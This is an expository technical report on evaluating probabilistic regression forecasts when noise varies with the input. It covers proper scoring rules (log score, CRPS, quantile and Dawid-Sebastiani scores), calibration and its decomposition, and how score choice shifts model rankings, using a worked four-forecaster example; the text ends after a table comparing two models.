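# Calibration of Predictive Densities under Heteroscedastic Noise

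## Predictive densities, changing noise and a running example

Regression predicts a number from other measurements, such as the wind speed at a turbine two hours from now, the redshift of a galaxy, or the energy of a molecule. An ordinary regression model outputs a single value, while a probabilistic regressor expresses its uncertainty by outputting a probability density over all the values the outcome might take. The density for a given input is called the predictive density, and F denotes its cumulative distribution function, so F(t) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at or below t. A user can use F to find an interval that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, or the probability that a river will overflow its banks.

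Checking whether those probabilities are right is harder than checking whether a point prediction is accurate. Data sets record outcomes but not the densities behind them, so we can't compare a predicted density with an observed one the way we can compare a predicted number with an observed number. The check is even harder when the noise in the outcomes changes from input to input.

### Noise that depends on the input

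Most work on the subject starts from one model:

y = m(x) + s(x) · e

Here x is the input, m(x) is the mean outcome at that input, e is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s(x) sets how widely the outcomes scatter. The noise is homoscedastic if s(x) is the same everywhere and heteroscedastic if it varies with x. *CAAL* (2026), a method for deciding which atmospheric cases to label next, uses this model with a normally distributed error as a convenient approximation.

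Noise can change for physical reasons. In fusion research, instruments record spectra of light from a hot plasma, and counting individual photons adds random scatter called shot noise. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes sharp spikes of this noise at the edges of spectral features. A single variance for the whole spectrum would not capture these spikes, so the paper's network predicts a separate variance for each channel.

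Whether noise counts as changing also depends on which inputs the model receives. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, illustrate this with y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·e, where x₁ fixes the mean and x₂ fixes the spread. The points follow a sloping line with even scatter when plotted against x₁ alone, but have a level mean and widening scatter when plotted against x₂ alone. For a model that sees only x₁, the noise is therefore the same everywhere, a mixture over all the values of x₂. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) adds that when a network's weights are random, the stated variance may change with the input, with the particular draw of weights, or with both. In this report, only change with the input counts as changing noise.

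### The forms a predictive density takes

The simplest form is a normal density, which needs only a mean and a variance. A neural network that outputs both for each input is called a mean-variance network, a design that Jordahn and colleagues trace to Nix and Weigend in 1994. Many such networks output the logarithm of the variance, so that any real number corresponds to a positive variance.

A normal density has one peak and thin tails whatever its mean and variance. A mixture, a weighted average of several densities, removes both restrictions. Mixture density networks output the weights, means and variances of several normal components, so they can represent an outcome that is likely to be either high or low but not in between. If all the components share one mean and differ only in variance, the mixture has a single peak but heavier tails than a normal density of the same variance. Jordahn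 and colleagues build this kind of mixture by fitting a separate variance estimate to each of several layers of a trained network and averaging the resulting normal densities.

Other models assume no particular shape for the density. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, contrast two recent families of neural networks for tabular data. Both take the training examples as part of their input and predict without further training. TabPFN divides the range of outcomes into bins and predicts a probability for each, giving a histogram. TabICLv2 predicts quantiles, the values below which stated shares of the outcomes should fall. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, describe 999 of them, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999. Because the quantiles are predicted separately, they may not be in increasing order, so the software sorts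 them. It then adds exponential tails beyond the lowest and highest quantiles and derives a density from the resulting distribution.

Turning such outputs into densities involves choices. Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, had to make several forms of output comparable, including normal models with constant and with changing variance, mixtures, histograms and quantiles. For histograms, they divided the probability in each bin by the bin's width, placed the result at the bin's centre, interpolated onto a grid of 200 points and rescaled the curve so that it integrated to one. For quantiles, they interpolated the cumulative distribution and differentiated it numerically. Another evaluator could smooth differently and get a somewhat different density at the same outcome from the same model output, which would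 affect any measure that uses the density at a single point.

The last common form is a sample. Weather services start a numerical model of the atmosphere from many slightly different initial states and treat the resulting runs, called an ensemble, as draws from a predictive distribution. Taken literally, a sample of n values is a staircase-shaped F that puts all its probability on those values. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that this staircase is a flawed forecast even when the draws come from the true distribution. A continuous outcome is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks among the n draws. With nine draws, the outcome falls outside their range in two cases out of ten, but the staircase puts no probability there, so an ensemble can look overconfident just because it is small.

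### One outcome per input

Each case has a true density, a stated density and an outcome. As Landsgesell and colleagues point out, an evaluator sees only the stated density and the outcome. There is usually just one outcome. No day's weather repeats exactly, and few patients share every measurement with another patient.

One outcome gives very little information about a spread. Suppose that the mean is 0 and a model states a standard deviation of 1. An outcome at least as far out as 2.5 then has a probability of about 1 per cent, whereas under a standard deviation of 3 the probability would be about 40 per cent. An outcome of 0.5 would be unsurprising under either. So a single outcome can sometimes suggest that a density is too narrow, but it can hardly ever show that one is too wide. Estimating the standard deviation of a normal distribution to within roughly 10 per cent takes about fifty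 outcomes from that same distribution.

Evaluators therefore pool cases. With homoscedastic noise, they can subtract the mean for its input from each outcome and treat a thousand cases at different inputs like a thousand repeats at one input. With heteroscedastic noise, the remainders come from different distributions, and the pooled distribution may not match the one at any input. Errors can also cancel. Suppose half the cases are quiet and half are noisy, and a model's 90 per cent intervals contain every quiet outcome but only 80 per cent of the noisy ones. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the stated intervals, is then 90 per cent over the pool, even though it is too high for the quiet cases and too low for the noisy ones.

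Grouping the cases before pooling helps, but the evaluator has to choose what to group them by. With many inputs, any group large enough to give a stable answer will usually still contain cases whose noise differs.

### Noise and ignorance

Part of the uncertainty in a prediction, called aleatoric, comes from scatter in the outcomes themselves. Another part, called epistemic, comes from the model's ignorance of the true relationship, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates the two with the law of total variance. If θ is the model's unknown parameters, the predictive variance is the average over θ of the outcome's variance given θ, plus the variance over θ of the outcome's mean given θ. For most practical problems the split depends on the model. The roll of a die is noise to a model that ignores how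 the die left the hand, but much less so to one that tracks it. Outcomes test only the total variance. A normal density with variance 5 is the same whether noise contributes 4 and ignorance 1 or the reverse, so no outcome can favour either split. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) gives a related negative result for models that express their ignorance by outputting a distribution over distributions. For ordinary predictions, proper scoring rules reward faithful reports because they are penalties that favour the true density on average, but there seems to be no loss function that does the same for reports of ignorance.

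### Calibration, auto-calibration and sharpness

Predictive densities are calibrated if the outcomes look like random draws from the densities that the model gave for them. Sharpness is how concentrated those densities are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. Sharpness can therefore be measured before any outcomes are observed. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts subject to calibration, and much of the later literature follows this recommendation.

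"Look like random draws" can be defined in several ways, and the strict definition is auto-calibration. A model is auto-calibrated if, for each density it predicts, the outcomes across all the cases with that prediction follow that density. In symbols, the probability that Y ≤ y, given the predicted F, equals F(y) for every y. Such a model can fairly be called "honest", since a user can take each predicted density at face value.

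A forecaster can be honest in this sense without knowing much. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, illustrate this with an outcome that is normal with mean μ and variance 1, where μ varies from case to case as a standard normal variable. A forecaster who sees μ gives a normal density with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees nothing gives a normal density with mean 0 and variance 2 every time, which is the correct distribution of outcomes over all cases together. Each forecast is ideal for the information behind it, and both are auto-calibrated, but the informed forecast is sharper. In a simulation of this set-up by Gneiting and colleagues, the central 90 per cent intervals were 3.29 wide for the informed forecaster and 4.65 wide for the uninformed one.

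Calibration given the input is a still stronger requirement, under which the stated density must equal the true density at every input. The uninformed forecaster fails it because the true density shifts with μ while the stated density does not. Gneiting and Resin leave this requirement outside their framework. They follow a principle proposed by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984, that an evaluator should judge forecasts only by the stated distributions and the outcomes. Under heteroscedastic noise, this means that the evaluator can't use the inputs, which are the only record that could show where the noise is high and where it is low.

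Resin and colleagues call even auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. A flexible regressor may never predict the same density twice, and each density may then have only one outcome to compare it with. Practical checks therefore test weaker properties, such as whether the values F(y), known as PIT values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all cases.

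When the noise changes, average interval width is an incomplete measure of sharpness, because a good model's intervals should be narrow at some inputs and wide at others. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend box plots that show the whole range of widths.

### Four forecasters

The running example is a small artificial problem in which the true mean is 0 at every input, so only the spread is in question. Outcomes are normal, with standard deviation 1 at half the inputs (the quiet ones) and 3 at the other half (the noisy ones). Four forecasters, A to D, each state a density for every input. N(sd) denotes a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation sd.

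| Forecaster | Density for a quiet input | Density for a noisy input | Stated sd, quiet / noisy | Stated chance of an outcome beyond ±3, quiet / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N(1) | N(3) | 1 / 3 | 0.3% / 32% |
| B | ½ N(1) + ½ N(3) | ½ N(1) + ½ N(3) | 2.24 / 2.24 | 16% / 16% |
| C | ½ N(1.5) + ½ N(1) | ½ N(3) + ½ N(2) | 1.27 / 2.55 | 2.4% / 23% |
| D | N(2.24) | N(2.24) | 2.24 / 2.24 | 18% / 18% |

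A uses the type of each input and gives the true density. B gives the same density for every input, an equal mixture of the two true densities. D also gives the same density for every input, but a normal one. Its variance is 5, the average of the true variances 1 and 9, so B and D have the same mean and variance and differ only in shape.

Like A, C distinguishes quiet inputs from noisy ones, but it assigns each a different density than A does. C is a case of a general construction by Gneiting and colleagues. For a noisy input, it averages the true noisy density with a copy of the quiet density stretched to twice its width. The result is an equal mixture of normals with standard deviations 3 and 2. For a quiet input, C uses the same shape at half the width, so the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1.

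An evaluator who receives only stated densities and outcomes can sort the cases of A and C into two groups, one for each density the forecaster uses. The cases of B and D cannot be sorted this way, so quiet and noisy outcomes stay mixed in a single pool unless someone has also recorded the inputs.

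## What proper scoring rules guarantee

A scoring rule needs only one outcome per density. It takes a stated density p and an outcome y and returns a penalty S(p, y), which the evaluator averages over all cases without having to sort them into groups. This average is of little use if a forecaster can lower it by stating a density other than the true one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace this problem to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

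### Propriety

Let q be the true density of the outcome Y, and let S(p, q) be the expected penalty for stating p, that is, the average of S(p, Y) when Y follows q. The scoring rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. The expected penalty has two parts. One is S(q, q), the entropy, which even a forecaster who knows the truth has to pay. The other is the excess S(p, q) − S(q, q), the divergence, which depends on how p differs from q. To prove that a score is proper, it is enough to show that the excess is never negative.

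The definition involves only one true density, but it extends directly to noise that changes with the input. At each input, whatever its noise level, the expected penalty is lowest when the model states the true density for that input, so the average over inputs is lowest when the model does this at every input. Waghmare and Ziegel also give the converse, that only proper scores have this property in every regression problem.

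A model that receives only some of the relevant inputs gets its lowest expected score by stating the distribution of outcomes given the inputs it has. In the running example, B states the same mixture every time, and that mixture is the true distribution of all outcomes together. Therefore, no other forecaster who states the same density every time can have a lower expected score than B.

### The log score

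The log score is −log p(y), with the natural logarithm. Its excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

S(p, q) − S(q, q) = ∫ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)] dy

The proof that this is never negative uses the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t and is an equality only at t = 1. With t = p(y)/q(y), and integrating wherever q is positive,

∫ q log(p/q) dy ≤ ∫ q (p/q − 1) dy = ∫ p dy − 1 ≤ 0.

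The excess is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is at least zero and equals zero only if p and q agree. The log score is therefore strictly proper.

If the true and stated densities are normal with the same mean, and their standard deviations are s and σ respectively, the expected log loss exceeds its minimum by log(σ/s) + s²/(2σ²) − ½. This excess grows like 1/σ² as σ shrinks towards zero, but only logarithmically as σ becomes large. Understating the noise by some factor therefore increases the expected loss more than overstating it by the same factor.

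The log score depends only on the stated density's value at the outcome. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) cites Bernardo's 1979 result that no other proper score has this property, apart from trivial variants such as a change of scale.

### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score compares cumulative distributions instead of densities:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

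Here 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold t and 0 otherwise. At a single threshold, F(t) is the stated probability of a yes-or-no event, and the squared gap is the Brier score for that event. If G is the true cumulative distribution, the event happens with probability G(t), and the expected squared gap is

(F(t) − G(t))² + G(t)(1 − G(t)).

If outcomes follow the distribution G, the expected CRPS of a forecast F is ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt + ∫ G(t)(1 − G(t)) dt. The second term does not depend on F, and the first is zero only if F and G are the same. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean.

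An equivalent form uses two independent draws X and X′ from the stated distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. On its own it would be improper, since a forecaster could minimise it by putting all the probability on the median. The second term corrects for this. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it is the absolute error.

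This form needs only draws, so it suits ensembles, which have no density for the log score. Averaging the second term over pairs of different draws gives an unbiased estimate of the CRPS of the distribution behind the sample. Averaging over all pairs, including each draw paired with itself, gives the CRPS of the sample's empirical distribution, which also penalizes the ensemble for being small.

For a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. Then

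CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. Suppose that forecaster A states N(3) for a noisy input and the outcome is 3. Then z = 1, Φ(z) = 0.841 and φ(z) = 0.242, and the score is 3 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564) = 1.81. The distance form agrees: draws from N(3) lie 3.50 from the outcome on average, half the average distance between two draws is 1.69, and the difference is 1.81. The log score of the same outcome is ½ log(2π) + log 3 + ½ = 2.52. Forecaster D, who states N(2.24), does slightly worse on both scores, with a CRPS of 1.92 and a log score of 2.62.

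### Scores for quantiles, means and variances

Some models output quantiles, and an evaluator can score each one without turning them into a density. For a stated quantile u at level τ, the quantile score, or pinball loss, is

2 (1{y ≤ u} − τ)(u − y).

At the 0.9 level, the loss is 0.2 for each unit by which u lies above the outcome and 1.8 for each unit by which it lies below. Raising u slightly therefore increases the loss by 0.2 per unit for outcomes below u and reduces it by 1.8 per unit for outcomes above u. These effects cancel when nine times as many outcomes lie below u as above it, that is, when u is the 90 per cent quantile.

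The quantile score, defined with a factor of 2 as in Gneiting and Resin, equals the CRPS when averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) defines the score without this factor, so the average of that version is half the CRPS. For a model such as TabICLv2, the average of the score with the factor over the model's 999 quantiles closely approximates the CRPS.

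The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the stated mean μ and variance σ². Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, give it for a single outcome as

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

If the true mean is m and the true variance is s², a forecast with mean μ and variance σ² has an expected Dawid-Sebastiani score of log σ² + (s² + (m − μ)²)/σ², which is lowest at μ = m and σ² = s². The score is proper but not strictly proper, because any density with the right mean and variance achieves this minimum. Forecasters B and D have the same mean and variance, so they get the same Dawid-Sebastiani score on every outcome. The log score and the CRPS are both lower on average for B, because only B has the right shape for the pooled outcomes.

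For a normal density, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is twice the log score, minus the constant log(2π). A mean-variance network trained on the normal log score therefore minimises the Dawid-Sebastiani score, and a good score is not evidence that the outcomes are normal.

### An improper measure

Averaging (σ − |y − μ|)² compares a stated standard deviation σ with the size of the error. With the correct mean, the expected value of this measure is lowest when σ equals the average absolute error, not the true standard deviation. For normal outcomes, the average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the true standard deviation.

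At a quiet input in the running example, the expected penalty is 0.404 for stating the true value of 1 and 0.363 for stating 0.80. A forecaster with the same information as A can therefore get a lower expected penalty than A by stating 0.80 for quiet inputs and 2.39 for noisy ones, even though the resulting 90 per cent intervals contain only 81 per cent of outcomes.

Dropping the logarithm from the log score causes a similar problem. With the penalty −p(y), a forecaster can improve the expected score by concentrating density at the most likely value. The quadratic score, ∫ p(t)² dt − 2p(y), fixes this by penalizing concentration. Its expected excess over the score of the true density q is ∫ (p(t) − q(t))² dt.

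Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2022 paper in which Rindt and colleagues found that two established scores for survival times are improper. Some outcomes in survival data are censored, meaning that the evaluator may know only that a patient lived beyond a certain date, so the usual proofs of propriety don't automatically apply.

### Reading log-likelihood values

A log score is hard to interpret on its own because a density has units. Converting a length from metres to centimetres spreads the same probability over 100 times as many units, so every density value falls by a factor of 100 and each log score rises by log 100, or 4.61. For a normal density with standard deviation 0.1 metres and an outcome at its centre, the log score is −1.38 in metres and 3.22 in centimetres. The same conversion multiplies the CRPS by 100.

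The first of these log scores is negative because a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. A log score's sign and distance from zero do not indicate the quality of the forecast. Scores from different data sets are also hard to compare, even in the same units, because the entropy differs. In the running example, the best possible expected log score is 1.42 for the quiet inputs and 2.52 for the noisy ones, so even the perfect forecaster A would have a worse average on a test set with a higher proportion of noisy cases.

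Differences in log score between models on the same cases are meaningful because changes of unit cancel. If one model's mean log score is lower by 0.1, the geometric mean of its densities at the outcomes is about 10 per cent higher. The comparison requires both models to use the same transformation of the outcome and to include the same constants. Some training code omits ½ log(2π), which lowers the score by 0.92 per case.

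The average log score can also depend heavily on a few cases. Under N(1), an outcome of 10 has a log score of 50.9, which adds about 0.05 to the average over a thousand test cases. An outcome of 30 would add about 0.45. If the stated density at any outcome is zero, the average is infinite. The CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance, so an outcome of 10 has a CRPS of 9.4 and adds less than 0.01 to the average.

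Ehm and Gneiting's weather example probably shows this effect. They scored 23,691 temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead by an ensemble of five model runs. Forecasts corrected by two statistical methods had mean log scores of 2.49 and 2.50. A normal density with the mean and variance of the five uncorrected runs had a mean log score of 21.4.

Errors of a few degrees can't produce such an average unless some of the stated standard deviations are very small, as they are when five runs happen to agree. The uncorrected ensemble's average Hyvärinen score of about 11,400 also suggests this, since the score for a normal density is (y − μ)²/σ⁴ − 2/σ². The quadratic score, which is much less sensitive to outcomes in the tails, ranked the forecasts in the same order, at about −0.10 for both corrected versions and 0.19 for the uncorrected one.

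Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the use. A forecaster who treats an event as practically impossible may deserve a very large penalty when it happens, but a single recording error can produce the same penalty. Looking at the individual penalties helps to tell the two cases apart. Discarding the worst few per cent before averaging is unsafe, because forecasters could then improve their scores by leaving out the tails.

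### Splitting a mean score

A poor mean score may come from miscalibrated densities, from densities that carry little information, or from outcomes that are hard to predict. In 1973, Allan Murphy introduced a decomposition of the Brier score that separates these causes, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends it to all proper scores.

The derivation compares three forecasts. The first is the stated distribution F. The second is its recalibrated version R, the actual distribution of outcomes among all cases in which the model states F. The third is M, the distribution of all outcomes pooled, used for every case. If S̄ denotes the expected score over all cases, then

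S̄(F) = [S̄(F) − S̄(R)] − [S̄(M) − S̄(R)] + S̄(M).

This is an identity because the extra terms cancel. The first bracket is miscalibration, the second is discrimination, and the last term is uncertainty. Meteorologists often call the first two reliability and resolution.

Among the cases with a given F, outcomes follow R, so under a proper score neither F nor M can have a lower expected score there than R. Both brackets are therefore at least zero. With a strictly proper score, the miscalibration is zero only if the model is auto-calibrated, and the discrimination is zero only if R always equals M.

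Pohle works this out for the earlier example of the informed and uninformed forecasters. He adds three more forecasters. The first knows the mean μ but gets its sign wrong, the second sees μ only with added noise and treats the noisy value as exact, and the third sees the same noisy value but allows for the noise correctly. The table gives the log-score results when the added noise ν has variance ½. The uncertainty is 1.766 in every row.

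| Forecaster | Stated mean and variance | Mean log score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0 and 2 | 1.766 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed | μ and 1 | 1.419 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Wrong sign | −μ and 1 | 3.419 | 2.000 | 0.347 |
| Noisy | μ + ν and 1 | 1.669 | 0.106 | 0.203 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | ⅔(μ + ν) and 4/3 | 1.563 | 0 | 0.203 |

The forecaster with the wrong sign discriminates as well as the informed one, because anyone who noticed the error could reverse the sign and recover μ. The noisy forecaster is overconfident but still has a lower (better) mean score than the calibrated but uninformed one, so a lower mean score does not prove better calibration.

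An auto-calibrated model has zero miscalibration, so its mean score is the average entropy of its stated densities, which measures their sharpness. Among such models, the sharpest has the lowest expected score. Pohle credits a 2011 paper by Tsyplakov with proving this version of the advice to seek sharpness subject to calibration. The result doesn't cover choices like the one between the noisy and the uninformed forecaster, where the better-informed forecaster is somewhat miscalibrated.

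### Estimating the parts

The mean score of F is easy to compute from data. For the CRPS, the uncertainty is also easy to compute, because it is the mean score of the empirical distribution of all outcomes. The log score requires a smoothed version of that distribution, because an empirical distribution has no density.

R is difficult to estimate. If the model never predicts the same density twice, each group contains one case, and the estimate of R puts all its probability on that case's outcome. The CRPS of this estimate is zero, so the estimated miscalibration equals the mean score, even for a perfect forecaster. Grouping similar densities avoids this, but the estimated miscalibration then depends on the choice of groups.

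An alternative is to split the CRPS one threshold at a time. At a fixed t, each stated distribution reduces to a single probability F(t), so the evaluator can sort the cases by it. Isotonic regression then estimates how often the event Y ≤ t happens, assuming only that this frequency does not fall as the stated probability rises. Where the observed frequencies do fall, the algorithm merges neighbouring cases until they no longer do. Integrating the results over t splits the whole CRPS. The same procedure works for quantiles, level by level, and Gneiting and Resin show that the estimated parts can't be negative. However, both versions measure miscalibration only at single thresholds or levels, so they may miss faults in the distribution as a whole.

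Arnold and colleagues propose a method that treats each stated distribution as a unit. It assumes that if one distribution is higher than another throughout, meaning its cumulative curve is nowhere above the other's, its outcomes also tend to be higher. This assumption lets the method combine information from cases with different densities.

The assumption helps much less when only the spread changes. The cumulative curves of N(1) and N(3) cross at 0, so neither distribution is higher than the other and the assumption places no constraint on the pair. If a model's densities all had the same mean but slightly different spreads, no two could be ordered, and each group would again contain only one outcome. Splitting by threshold avoids this problem because any two probabilities can be ordered.

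Changes in miscalibration are easier to estimate than its level, which Gruber and Buettner point out has no unbiased estimator in general. They consider one-to-one recalibration, which keeps different stated densities different. This recalibration leaves the groups of cases unchanged, and therefore also R, the discrimination and the uncertainty. Any change in the expected score is then a change in miscalibration, which the evaluator can estimate from the difference between the two mean scores.

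One experiment recalibrated a network that predicted sale prices of residential buildings from a data set of 372 records. It adjusted the network's variances with a linear function chosen using the Dawid-Sebastiani score. At the end of training, the average predicted variance was 0.82 and the mean squared error was 2.57. Recalibration raised the average variance to 3.32, so the network went from severely overconfident to somewhat underconfident.

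### What the guarantee leaves open

Propriety concerns expected scores, so a wrong density can beat the true one on a particular outcome or, by chance, over a whole test set. If the outcome at a noisy input is exactly 0, for example, D gets a better log score (1.72) than A (2.02), although A is correct. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a difference in mean scores is large enough to be convincing.

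A near-optimal expected score under a proper scoring rule also does not guarantee that a forecast's extreme tails are accurate. Suppose that outcomes are standard normal and that a forecaster reports a mixture of the true density, with weight 0.999, and a heavy-tailed Student t density with two degrees of freedom, with weight 0.001. The reported density is at least 0.999 times the true one everywhere, so the expected log score rises by at most about 0.001. But the reported probability of an outcome beyond ±10 is about 1 in 100,000, when the true probability is about 10⁻²³. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a general theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb, which shows that, under weak conditions, for any true distribution there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the true distribution.

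The most practical limitation concerns models that are all somewhat wrong. The inequality compares the truth with everything else, and it does not determine the order of two wrong densities. Suppose that the truth is N(1), one model states N(0.5) and another states N(2). The expected excess penalties are:

| Stated density | Log score excess | CRPS excess |
|---|---|---|
| N(0.5) | 0.81 | 0.046 |
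| N(2) | 0.32 | 0.092 |

The wide density has the better expected log score, but the narrow one has the better expected CRPS. These expected values are exact, so more data would not settle the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel consider this unavoidable and advise choosing the score to suit the application. That choice can affect rankings of trained models, which are practically never exactly right. With heteroscedastic noise, it also affects how much each case counts, because the CRPS gives more weight to noisy cases. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS is designed to correct this.

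## How unequal noise changes what an average score rewards

An average score counts every test case once, but some cases can affect it much more than others. When the noise varies, their influence depends on which proper score the evaluator uses. The ranking of two models can therefore change with the score, partly because scores weight noisy and quiet cases differently, and partly because they differ in how they penalize densities that are too wide or too narrow.

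### How much each case counts

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, define local scale invariance, a property that only some scores have. Suppose an outcome's true density has mean m and standard deviation s, and a model predicts a density of the same shape with mean m + a·t·s and standard deviation s + b·t·s. The numbers a and b set the kind of error, and t sets its size relative to s. Because the expected penalty is lowest at t = 0, its excess over that minimum is approximately a constant times t² for small t. A score is locally scale invariant if this constant does not depend on m or s.

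The condition applies to the excess, not to the expected score itself. If the expected score also had to stay the same when the true and stated densities widened together, a perfect forecaster with wide densities would score as well as one with narrow densities, so the score would not reward sharpness.

Bolin and Wallin prove that the log score is locally scale invariant. For the CRPS the constant grows in proportion to s, and for the squared error of the stated mean it grows in proportion to s². With normal densities, the expected excess for a small error is approximately:

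| Error | Log score | CRPS | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation wrong by a fraction t | t² | 0.14 t² s | 0 |
| Mean wrong by t standard deviations | 0.5 t² | 0.28 t² s | t² s² |

In the running example, a 10 per cent error in the stated standard deviation adds about 0.01 to the expected log score of any case, quiet or noisy. It adds 0.0014 to the expected CRPS of a quiet case and 0.0042 to that of a noisy one. The CRPS also puts relatively little weight on the spread. An error in the standard deviation raises the expected CRPS half as much as an equally large error in the mean, but raises the expected log score twice as much.

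The CRPS belongs to a family called energy scores, which raise the distances |X − y| and |X − X′| to a power β between 0 and 2. The constant then grows as s^β, so β controls how much the noisy cases dominate. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate the effect of β with five toy models that predict single values instead of densities. One model is exact except for an error of 2 on a fifteenth of the input range. It ranks first at β = 0.2 but fourth at β = 2, where errors are squared.

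The difficulty comes from averaging cases whose scales differ, not from the choice of units. A change of unit multiplies every model's CRPS by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts* (Kleen, 2024) shows that all the commonly used scores are robust to rescaling the whole data set in this way.

Bolin and Wallin's simplest example has two normal outcomes with mean 0, one with standard deviation 0.1 and the other with standard deviation 1. They calculate how a model's expected average score changes as its predicted standard deviations move away from the true ones. The log score is equally sensitive to relative errors in either, while the CRPS depends mostly on the noisier outcome. By the formula for normal densities, predicting 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the average CRPS only as much as predicting 1.27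 instead of 1. A model could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the less noisy outcome and make up for it with a modest advantage on the noisier one.

They find the same imbalance in daily counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Their regression model predicts each count from ten variables, including the weekday and the number of schools, shops and transport stops nearby. It gives each count a variance of μ + μ²/k, where μ is the expected count and k is a fitted constant, so forecasts for busy streets are much more uncertain in absolute terms. Leaving out the 20 or so segments with the highest expected counts, less than a tenth of the data, cut the average CRPS by half. A model that improved the forecasts for most streets could easily have a worse average CRPS because of a few busy ones.

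### Too wide or too narrow

Slightly overstating the spread worsens the expected score about as much as slightly understating it. For large errors, the log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, while the CRPS does the reverse, as the earlier comparison of N(0.5) and N(2) showed. The table extends that comparison to a normal outcome with any standard deviation s and adds the quadratic score.

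| Score | Stated sd is 2s | Stated sd is s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| CRPS | 0.092 s | 0.046 s |
| Quadratic score | 0.066 / s | 0.133 / s |

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove the CRPS result for every family of distributions that differ only in scale, normal or not. The excess CRPS, ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt, stays the same when the stated distribution F and the true distribution G trade places. Stating a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore gives the same excess as stating 1 when the truth is 2. Dividing all values by 2 turns the second case into stating 0.5 when the truth is 1, and halves the integral. So doubling the standard deviation produces exactly twice as much excess CRPS as halving it, and tripling it produces three times as much as dividing it by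 three.

The rescaling step also shows that the excess CRPS is proportional to s for relative errors of any size. The excess quadratic score is symmetric in the same way but shrinks as the scale grows, so both effects reverse. The quadratic score penalizes densities that are too wide less than those that are too narrow, and a quiet case in the running example counts three times as much as a noisy one.

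No such general result holds for the log score, because its excess changes when the two distributions are swapped. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the log score penalizes a density that is too wide less than one that is too narrow in the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma scale families. In the inverse gamma family it penalizes the wide density more, and they point out that for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution the two penalties are equal.

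If some candidate models are overconfident and others underconfident, selecting by CRPS will tend to favor the overconfident ones, and selecting by log score will usually favor the underconfident ones. Buchweitz and colleagues found rankings that fit this pattern in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of epidemic forecasts from many teams. Only three of ten leading forecasters had the same rank under both scores. One was sixth by log score and second by CRPS, and another was fourth by log score and eighth by CRPS. Forecasters with relatively wide densities generally ranked at least as high by log score as by CRPS, while the reverse was true of those with narrow densities. Forecasts from the M5 Uncertainty Competition, a retail competition, gave a similar result. But real forecasts also differ in their means, shapes and tails, so we can't tell from these rankings how much of the difference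 in rank is due to the asymmetry.

### Two models that change places

Both effects can act in the same direction. Suppose two models, Wide and Narrow, forecast the outcomes of the running example, whose true densities are N(1) at quiet inputs and N(3) at noisy ones. Wide is correct at the quiet inputs but doubles the standard deviation at the noisy ones. Narrow is correct at the noisy inputs but halves the standard deviation at the quiet ones.

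| Model | Quiet inputs | Noisy inputs | Mean log score excess | Mean CRPS excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | N(1) | N(6) | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | N(0.5) | N(3) | 0.40 | 0.02 |

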